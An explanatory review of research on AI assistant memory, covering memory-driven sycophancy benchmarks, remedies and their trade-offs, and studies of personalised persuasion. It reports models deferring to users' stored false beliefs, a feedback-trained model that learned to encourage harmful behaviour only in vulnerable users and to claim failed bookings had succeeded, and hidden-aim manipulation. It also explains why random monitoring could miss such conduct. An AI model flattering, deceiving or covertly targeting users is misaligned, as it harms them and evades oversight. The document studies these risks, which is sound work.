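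On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's sycophancy was 5.7% with the full conversation and 41.2% with Mem0. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% on the questions alone to 55.7% with Mem0, barely better than guessing between two options. Mem0 produced these changes by supplying only a sentence or two of text, an average of 1.3 entries or about 47 tokens.

The table gives the sycophancy rates of all five models on the moral questions. GPT-5.2's figures differ slightly from those above because they average three runs instead of five.

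| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to 3.5% with Mem0, and the highest rate for any model and memory system was 14.4%. Lena's question about migraines has a factual answer, so a strong model would probably have rejected the belief in her file more often than not. It would be more likely to agree with her if her file recorded that she thinks people should look after themselves first, and she asked whether it was fair to resign without warning a colleague who depended on her.

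Moral questions also differ in that it can be reasonable to defer to the person asking. One of the dilemmas is whether John should break up with Lisa by text message. Bensal and colleagues used a collection that excluded norms people found controversial, so most people would agree on the better choice. But someone who has explained at length why she would rather end a relationship by text may want advice that takes this into account. The 41% is therefore a good measure of how often the memory changed the answer, but it probably overestimates how often the memory made the answer clearly wrong.

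### Why accepting a correction matters

Bensal and colleagues compared first conversations in which the assistant endorsed the user's mistake with ones in which it challenged the mistake. With Mem0, the challenge barely reduced GPT-5.2's later sycophancy on moral questions, which was 43.7% after an endorsement and 42.1% after a challenge. The reduction was larger when the model had the full conversation (from 15.5% to 5.3%) and when it used Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant said (from 24.8% to 15.7%).

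The user's reaction mattered far more. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In one such example, Mem0 stored both that the user "previously believed" a type of pain came from pressure on nerves and that the user "now understands" the role of tissue damage. If Lena had written back that it might be a coincidence, her entry would probably have recorded her doubt. So the software tends to keep a correction only if the user accepted it, although users who didn't accept it are more likely to need it again.

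Memory can also make answers better. In another version, the simulated user was right, and the researchers counted how often the memory moved GPT-5.2 from a wrong answer to the right one. This happened about 87% of the time on moral questions with Mem0 and MemOS, and about 40% on science. The moral figure comes from only about ten questions, since the model got nearly all the others right by itself. Still, a nurse who knows more than the model about wound care should benefit if the assistant remembers her views, and she would lose that benefit if it ignored all its users' beliefs.

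Losing the correction explains only part of the effect. The researchers also varied the stored text and the surrounding instructions separately. On moral questions, extracted memories presented as memories produced 31.2% sycophancy. The full conversation produced 21.4% when presented as memory and 12.6% when presented with almost no explanation. The stored text and its presentation therefore both contribute, and the text seems to contribute more.

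### Cases chosen because they cause failure

MIST tests each model on the exact point the user was wrong about. In ordinary use, this situation arises only if the assistant has stored a user's mistaken belief and the user then asks a question related to it. Dash and colleagues found that only about 6% of ChatGPT's memory entries recorded beliefs of any kind, and nobody has measured how often users ask questions related to a false one.

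PersistBench is even further from ordinary use, and its headline figures are easy to misread. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with 4 to 16 memory entries and a new question. In 200 cases, the question called for a neutral answer, but the memories contained a belief or trait that could bias it. Another 200 tested cross-domain leakage, in which a model uses a memory from one part of a user's life in a reply where it is irrelevant. If Lena asked how to help her sister sleep, for example, the assistant might assume that her sister also stays up writing. Pulipaka and colleagues saw this mistake often enough to name it "Parallel World". The last 100 cases tested whether models used memories that were helpful.

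The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy, and three models failed every sycophancy case. The researchers searched for cases that cause failure, so these rates don't estimate how often an assistant misuses memory in daily life. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judging model scored how badly the answers failed. A search algorithm then repeatedly generated and tested variations on the cases with the worst failures. Of 875 candidate leakage cases, 251 remained after tests on three more models and the removal of near-duplicates, and human reviewers approved 204 of those.

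The scoring rule raises the rates further. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times, and failed the case if any reply was bad. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 59% by this rule but 36% with a single reply per case. For the median model, the single-reply rates were 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a single misuse of memory can have serious consequences, which is reasonable for a stress test. They also say that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use, but that is hard to accept given how the cases were selected.

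The judging model made mistakes too. When it and a human scored the same replies, they agreed roughly 78% of the time on whether a reply had failed. The human confirmed only 68% of the leakage failures that the model flagged.

In the benchmark's control tests, five of the models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average without any memories. That figure may be too high, because the judge saw the user's beliefs and could have mistaken chance agreement for deference. In a sample of 50 cases, replacing the memories with those of another invented user lowered the sycophancy failure rate from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. So the content of the memories causes most of the failures, though the tests can't show how common such content is.

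A low leakage rate does not necessarily show that a model uses memory well. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the leakage cases, but it also failed to make full use of helpful memories 53% of the time, so it may have made little use of memory in general. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the leakage cases and only 2% of the helpful ones, but it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases, which required it to resist stored beliefs. Models seem to be better at recognising that a memory is irrelevant than at contradicting one that is relevant.

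### Two weeks of real conversations

Real chat histories contain fewer traps. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework and budgeting to anime.

The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user was at fault in any way. Each model answered without context, with a student's complete chat history, and with a memory profile that software had distilled from that history. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context and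 the estimated change, in percentage points, with each type of context.

| Model | Sycophancy without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

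The profiles were not chosen for containing a view on the disputed behaviour, yet one about a student's courses and cooking apparently made three of the models less willing to say that she had behaved badly. This differs from Lena's case, where a particular belief reappears in a particular answer. Removing false beliefs from the file would not prevent this effect.

Memory may not be the main cause, though. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise their replies when they supplied profiles, but not when they supplied full histories. They suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. The DeepMind trial had the same weakness. Length may also play a part. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 9 points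 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12 points for Gemini with real histories.

The study also looked at a subtler kind of agreement. Students rated how closely short explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own politics. Explanations written with access to a student's chat history were no closer on average, but they were about a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model could correctly infer the student's views from the history. The researchers didn't test memory profiles in this part of the study. But a stored entry such as "votes Green" would save the model from inferring the student's views, so this form of sycophancy could well be stronger with memory.

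### Newer models and conflicting memories

GPT-5.1's steadiness suggests that context need not make a model sycophantic, but some newer models still have the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more recent model than any in PersistBench. On factual questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.3% without memory to between 56% and 63% with the memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's remembered error rose from 18.7% to between 32% and 43%. In one example of such a memory, a user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space.

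These factual results are much worse than those in MIST, though the two aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differ. In MemSyco-Bench, giving DeepSeek the full conversation was about as harmful as giving it extracted memories (61.7% accuracy), whereas in MIST the full conversation did little harm. This is likely because MIST's assistant had corrected the user, and a full conversation can protect later answers only if it contains useful information such as that correction.

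Better retrieval would not solve the problem either. Xiang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was used with three memory systems, 61% to 62% of the errors came after the software had found the relevant memory. In a test of preferences that the user had since changed, the memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but Qwen answered correctly in only 24% of those. DeepSeek scored 73% overall on the same test with A-Mem, so a stronger model helps considerably. Even if Lena told her assistant that she was back with her partner, a weak model might receive both entries and still suggest one-bedroom flats.

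A model sometimes defers to an opinion the user never held. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested models on *MirageBench*, which is built on 150 invented people, and sorted their claims about users into grounded, reasonable, stereotyped and fabricated. Nearly half of the claims stated something the person had never communicated. The share was much lower in ChatGPT's saved entries, where Dash and colleagues found that users had stated 77% directly or in other words. The two studies measured different things, since the first examined what models say when personalising a reply and the second examined what ChatGPT saved. The gap would narrow if software saved the models' guesses as memories. A pilot with two invented users suggested that guesses can accumulate this way, but it was far too small to show how often this happens.

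All of these tests used models older than the best ones available in late 2026. The rates for current assistants may be lower, as the contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek suggests, but a model's age doesn't reliably predict its rate. On PersistBench, Gemini 3 Pro did worse on sycophancy than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to send the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter based on cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when a question and a memory are very similar in meaning. The software includes a memory m with a question q only if

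cos(q, m) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. As τ rose from 0 to 0.6, average sycophancy fell from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to zero. But failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter was little better than having no memory.

A harmful memory can be closer to the subject of a request than a helpful one. Lena's supplement is closely related to a question about migraines, while her shellfish allergy may be far from the subject of a request for a quick pasta dish, even though it could matter a great deal there. A filter strict enough to exclude the supplement might therefore exclude the allergy first. Having a second language model choose the memories worked better against leakage but hardly affected sycophancy, presumably because a belief about migraines looks relevant to a question about migraines.

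The table compares the main remedies. Bensal and colleagues tested theirs on the moral questions, using GPT-5.2 with Mem0. Without the remedy, the sycophancy rate was 41.0%. They measured recall with a separate set of 1,986 questions about long conversations, and unmodified Mem0 scored 73.6%.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strict similarity filter (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy 88% to 14%; leakage 50% to 0% | Failure to use helpful memories 20% to 97% |
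| A second model selects memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage 50% to 31%; sycophancy almost unchanged | Failure to use helpful memories 19% to 27% |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages too (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% to 20.3%; recall 75.2% | Stores the assistant's views as the user's |
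| Summaries that record both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy 41.0% to 12.8%; recall 75.7% | No way to update old summaries |
| Instruction to use memory with caution (Xiang and colleagues) | Up to 31.6 points better when memory conflicts with evidence | Personalised answers 13 to 21 points worse |

Warnings appeal to developers because they take almost no effort to add. They work best when they specify which memories to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the wording of their instructions to models. The resulting instructions, to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as fact, balanced safety and usefulness better than an instruction to ignore memories by default.

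Users might try to warn the assistant themselves by asking "Are you sure?" When Xiang and colleagues added this question automatically, DeepSeek's performance fell by an average of 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. The question gave the model no new evidence, and the misleading memory was still in the context. Lena would do better to ask what doctors recommend to people who have never tried the supplement, although the software might still retrieve the entry.

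Summaries that include what the assistant said address the cause more directly. For each stretch of conversation, Bensal and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a short account of who had said what. These summaries were about as compressed as ordinary memories, so extra text doesn't explain the improvement. Lena's summary might read: "Lena says a supplement cures her migraines. The assistant said trials had found no benefit. She was not persuaded." A model that received this summary in June would see both her belief and the correction.

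The researchers tested this only with Mem0 as the baseline, and they don't recommend replacing extraction with summaries in real products. Their version could not reconcile a new summary with an old one, so they expect it to perform worse as a user's history grows and the summaries start to contradict each other. ChatGPT's continually rewritten summary is designed to handle changes over time, but it would help with sycophancy only if it also recorded what the assistant had said. A summary about the user alone could lose a correction as easily as a list of entries does.

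Mem0 normally extracts memories mainly from what the user says, so the researchers relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's to make it draw on those too. Sycophancy halved, but the entries mixed up the user's views with the assistant's. In the case of John and Lisa, the new entry attributed to the user both the view that a text was better and the assistant's point that breakups should happen in person. Lena's file would likewise record that she doubted her own supplement. The answers she gets might improve, but anyone who read the file to learn what she thinks would get a false account.

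### What an agreeable answer does to its reader

None of these benchmarks measured how the answers affect the people who read them. The best evidence on that comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments on flattery with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model set up either to endorse what they had done or to question it.

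After talking to the agreeable model about their own conflicts, people felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

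People also rated the agreeable advice as better, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Despite the paper's title, an intention to return after a single encounter is far from dependence. Some participants described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement.

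Warmth did not explain the effect on judgement. In one experiment, whether replies were friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth did increase attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Making an assistant colder might therefore reduce attachment without making it less likely to convince people that they had done nothing wrong.

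The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable replies with critical ones. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more contrite, rather than from agreeable replies making them more stubborn. This distinction matters less for memory, because in the study of students' histories, models with memory suggested less often that the user was at fault at all.

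The experiments did not vary memory, so any link to it is an inference. A rough estimate of memory's effect on a person's judgement is

effect of memory ≈ increase in share of sycophantic replies × effect of a sycophantic reply

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the memory profile added 45 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.45 × 1.03, or about 0.46 points on the seven-point scale of feeling in the right. The estimate is about 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4 and close to zero for GPT-5.1. These figures assume that the short replies in one study would affect people as much as a whole conversation did in the other, which is doubtful. They also attribute the full increase to memory, though some of it may be due to the instruction to personalise. The estimates are most useful for showing how much the effect varies between models.

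Memory could also make agreement more persuasive than it was in these experiments. A reply that mentions Lena's history may seem to rest on a careful study of her case when it only repeats what she said in February. But she may also recognise her own opinion and discount it. The DeepMind trial does little to show which is more likely, because it measured how willing people were to act on advice, not whether the advice had become more agreeable.

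An experiment could settle much of this by recruiting people with a harmless misconception and having an assistant correct it. A week later, the participants would ask a related question of a model with no memory, an entry recording only their belief, or a summary that included the correction. The researchers would give the model the same instructions in all three conditions and then measure what participants believed. They could also check whether participants whose misconception the model had agreed with restated it more confidently in later conversations. If so, the software could store those restatements, and the model would have more statements of the misconception to agree with the next time it answered.

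## How remembered details can be used to influence a user

An assistant can echo Lena's opinion of her supplement without anyone intending it to. Someone with something to gain could also deliberately use her file to influence her. It records that she separated from her partner in March, can't sleep and is thinking of leaving her job, which is more than most salespeople know about a customer. It is less clear how much these details would help someone persuade her, since experiments on personalised persuasion have found effects ranging from sizeable to slightly negative.

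### Persuasion and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2018), shortens this to "hidden influence". Persuasion is open, so a good adviser can influence someone without manipulating her.

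Suppose Lena writes at one in the morning that she wants to resign. She might get any of these replies:

- "You told me you separated in March. If you now pay the rent alone, work out how long your savings would last before you resign."
- "You've had a hard year, and you shouldn't have to face this by yourself. Our coaching plan is half price until 2 a.m." The company has worked out that Lena is easier to sell to when she is tired and lonely, and doesn't tell her so.
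- "People who leave a job soon after a separation usually end up isolated." The assistant has no evidence for this. The company wants to stop users from making big decisions at night, and frightening them works.

The advice about savings uses a sensitive entry, but Lena can see which fact it relies on and judge whether that fact matters. The coaching offer, like the late-night subscription offer in the first section, is manipulation by any of the usual definitions.

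The warning about isolation is harder to classify. It hides its purpose and plays on a fear, so it fits Susser and colleagues' definition, even though it might save Lena from a rash decision. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, instead bases its test on whose interests the influence serves. The warning does better on that test, but the paper's criteria for acceptable influence also include transparency and room for an informed refusal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) leaves the user's weaknesses out of its definition, which requires only that the system covertly steer her towards an objective she doesn't know about.

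*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a reply is manipulative from the question of whether it is wrong. This seems the most sensible way to describe the warning, which manipulates Lena for her own good. She might forgive it, or she might not once she learned that the claim was made up.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Klenk and Hancock (2019) object that whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy has to be tested and can't be settled by definition. If Lena dismissed the coaching offer and went to bed, the company would still have tried to manipulate her, but her autonomy would be intact.

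The objection implies that counting manipulative replies doesn't measure the damage they do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine studies of 10,101 people, therefore measures both how often a model uses manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline.

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, then scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulation and deception. Almost none of the scores were related to how much people's beliefs had changed. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14.

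### Inferring a trait or a weak moment

To use Lena's memory file against her, software would have to infer something useful from it, then use that inference to choose what to say or when to say it. To get better at this, it would also have to learn from her responses.

The ability to infer private traits from a user's data has the most evidence behind it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research showing that digital records can predict sensitive traits and that language models can infer private attributes from ordinary text. They add that this ability doesn't mean every assistant builds a profile of its users.

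Inferred traits also stay accurate for a long time. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) measured people's personalities twice, roughly six to nine months apart, and the scores correlated at about 0.88. A correct inference about a user's personality in spring would mostly still hold in winter. Moments of vulnerability pass more quickly, but they are easy to spot when, for example, a user sends a message at two in the morning.

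Knowing someone's traits doesn't necessarily tell you what will change their mind. Shen and colleagues had four models predict how far each participant's belief would shift, based on the conversation and the participant's initial belief. Adding demographic details and personality scores made little difference overall. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the real shifts was 0.460 without this information and 0.453 with it. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly improved, from 0.384 to 0.424.

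### Choosing a message to suit the person

Most experiments on tailoring a message to a person last a single session. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates, on subjects such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

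In *Artificial empathy*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, Kuhn describes the result as AI being nearly twice as effective as people when it has biographical information. But this comparison combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 rather than a person. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, so the facts account for an odds ratio of about 1.49 (1.812/1.219). The original paper called that difference statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, fixed a calculation error and raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. With only 150 debates of each type, the study can't rule out that the facts made no difference, or that they doubled the odds.

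Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits instead. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people who were, for example, extraverted or especially concerned with fairness. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant. Many of the tests compared two tailored messages, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts, so a message could do better because the other one put the reader off. In the last study, a cleaner comparison, 297 people saw a generic and a tailored advertisement for each of two products, a weekend in Rome and a pair of trainers, and said what they would pay.

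The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The personalised models received participants' opinions on the issue and their reasons, in their own words. Some versions also used nine other facts about the participant, such as age and political party.

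Assistants with memory often explain a new subject in terms of the user's job or hobbies. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this practice with 407 participants, who read that experts had recommended a budget for the risks of an invented flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone, but it told half of the participants that it would explain things through their own background.

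The table shows what personalisation added in each study.

| Study | What the model knew | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of greater agreement 48.7% higher (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Would pay $117 more, on a scale up to $2,000 |
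| Matz and colleagues, trainers | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Would pay $5 more, on a scale up to $150; not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine other facts | No personal information | 0.43 points more persuasive out of 100 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | Job or studies, and hobbies | Same arguments without the references | 7.1 points less persuasive out of 100 |

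In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, other methods changed opinions much more than personalisation did. Telling the models only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling them to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Yazan and colleagues found that mentioning people's backgrounds made the assistant less persuasive. A warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis, cancelled this loss but did not make the personalised assistant more persuasive than the plain one. Personalisation also did not detectably change what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

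### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because a badly tailored message can do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic appeals, while correctly tailored ones raised more in only one of two studies. A test that compares matched messages only with mismatched ones will therefore exaggerate the benefit of personal data. Errors in a user's file also limit what anyone could gain from it. If the file lists Lena as lonely but she is back with her partner, an appeal to her loneliness will probably fail.

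The apparent effect of a message also depends on what researchers measure. In a preregistered sub-study by Matz and colleagues, people rated matched messages as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion that adapts to a person's physiological state without telling them, separates how persuasive an argument seems from how much it changes opinion. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donation decisions.

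The kind of information used could be another reason. In an earlier study, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to demographic details made them no more persuasive. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that this doesn't rule out effective personalisation by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and said their result might be a lower bound. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a characteristic shouldn't help if it matters little to the person. Lena may not care that an argument suits her age group, but she would probably notice one about her separation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* gives some support to tailoring by personality traits. Participants found real political advertisements more persuasive when the wording suited how open they were to new experiences,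 though this study too measured only how persuasive the advertisements seemed.

Conversation is also a form of tailoring, because someone who argues with a chatbot tells it her objections and it can answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Facts supplied in advance may add little to what people reveal within a few minutes. This could well explain the small effect in the largest study, though the study didn't test this.

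*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, than whether personalisation works, because a personalised approach always has more options than a generic one. In principle, a persuader can always ignore extra information, but the flood-barrier experiment suggests that a model told to mention someone's job will do so even when this weakens the argument.

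### From one session to months of memory

These experiments don't test a record like Lena's, built up over months from her own conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, and most of the studies it reviewed tested one-off situations. Experiments published in 2026 haven't tested such a record either. Shen and colleagues personalised their model with answers to a questionnaire, and Yazan and colleagues used details about jobs, studies and hobbies.

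The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues is the closest thing to a test, but it did not examine whether a model with memory could move people towards a position someone else had chosen. In a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations and changed its instructions to prevent this. That was responsible, but it meant the trial tested memory without one of the ways it might influence people.

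Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect even though their models had people's own reasons for their opinions as well as demographic facts. But someone's reasons for a political view reveal much less than a record of what she fears, when she can't sleep and which advice she took last time. None of these experiments timed the persuasion to suit the person, and such timing may be the most valuable thing a long record makes possible.

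Repetition adds more uncertainty. Suppose personalisation makes each conversation more persuasive by b points, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next conversation. Over many conversations, the total approaches

b + br + br² + … = b/(1 − r)

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. If b is 0.43 and Lena has one such conversation a month, the total levels off at 0.43/0.6, or about 0.7 points. If she has one every day and the effect fades at the same rate, r is about 0.97 and the total levels off at about 14 points. The daily figure is surely too high, because repeating an argument adds less each time. Nobody has measured whether the part due to personalisation lasts as long as the rest. Still, the single-session result is compatible with either a trivial or a substantial long-term effect.

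### Learning from the response

Software can also record how a person reacts to different kinds of appeal. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a system for selling car insurance that remembers which approaches have worked on each customer and why. It puts these notes into the prompt, as an ordinary assistant does with memory entries, so the model doesn't need retraining.

They tested it on 60 invented customers who renew their insurance every year for a decade. Between renewals, a customer may have an accident or a change in income, which affects how she negotiates. To generate the practice conversations, the researchers used a simulated seller that chooses among six strategies, such as logical or emotional appeals. If it has just used strategy s, the chance that it uses s′ next is

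P(s′) = W(s, s′) × m(s′) / (sum of the same product over all six strategies)

W is a weight that the software has learned for this customer, and m is how well the strategy suits her latest message. A judging model scores the most recent exchanges, and the software raises or lowers the weight of the strategy it just used by up to 0.005. Suppose the weight for an emotional appeal is 0.20, the other five weights add up to 0.80 and every m is 1. After twenty uses that each earn the full increase, the weight is 0.30, and the chance of another emotional appeal has risen from 20% to 27%.

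MERIT scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two underlying models, higher than the other memory systems in the comparison. Language models wrote most of the customers' lines, so the result shows that someone can build such a system, but not that it would sell more insurance to real people. A customer knows that an insurer wants her to renew, but she wouldn't know that it keeps notes on which appeals she gives in to.

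The evidence from real people is about learning what persuades people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This increased the shift by 2.32 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for commercial ones, compared with 0.43 for personalisation. On this evidence, a company that wanted to persuade its users would do better to study all of them together than to study an individual user such as Lena.

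### Targeting that nobody asked for

Training can also unintentionally produce a model that singles out vulnerable users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated the model's replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

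The conversations resembled therapy, ticket booking, advice about risky choices, and political discussion. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to take drugs and told them that failed bookings had succeeded.

Few real users would reward all of this, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions presented them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everyone else. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't hint at gullibility, as long as those of the two groups differed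 in some other way.

Simple arithmetic explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a share p of users give an average rating of h to a harmful reply and c to a careful one, with h greater than c. Everyone else prefers careful replies. A model that singles out the minority earns more on average than one that is careful with everybody, and the difference is

p × (h − c)

This is positive however small p is. If the model can tell the users apart, a small p weakens the pressure towards targeting but doesn't reverse it, so targeting can arise without an engineer choosing the targets.

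The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

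The study did not test persistent memory. Its model got the telling details from the description at the start of each conversation. Memory could supply such details in every conversation. Lena might ask a practical question on a good day and still get the reply meant for a vulnerable user, because her file includes the sleepless nights. Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that a memory function could lead a model to behave harmfully with only one particular user.

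Later work supports only parts of this account. The researchers found similar behaviour in other small models, but always with simulated users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions. Kuhn recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that users complained. That shows what can go wrong when a company optimises for approval, but the model flattered users in general rather than singling out vulnerable ones.

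Shen and colleagues showed in 2026 that an AI with a hidden aim can influence real people. In some conversations, they secretly instructed GPT-4o to pursue a harmful goal, such as making the user more dependent on AI or more willing to make risky investments. This doubled the odds that the user's belief moved in the harmful direction. They also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

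In simulations, training can lead an assistant to target users, and assistants that researchers have given hidden aims can sway real people. Nobody seems to have shown both together in an assistant that people use outside research.

### What random checks would miss

A company might look for such behaviour by reading a random sample of conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant manipulates the user in 2% of them. The chance that 100 random checks all miss it is

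0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. To bring this below 1%, the company would need about 228 checks. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise manipulation whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, each check has a 1% chance of success, and 100 checks fail about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). That isn't a pessimistic assumption, since the models that Williams and colleagues used as judges often failed to notice the subtler steering.

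If the behaviour depends on memory and the company runs its checks on test accounts with empty files, no number of checks will find it. Li and colleagues warn more generally against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contains nothing unacceptable. Each reply can be harmless by itself while the replies together push someone in one direction.

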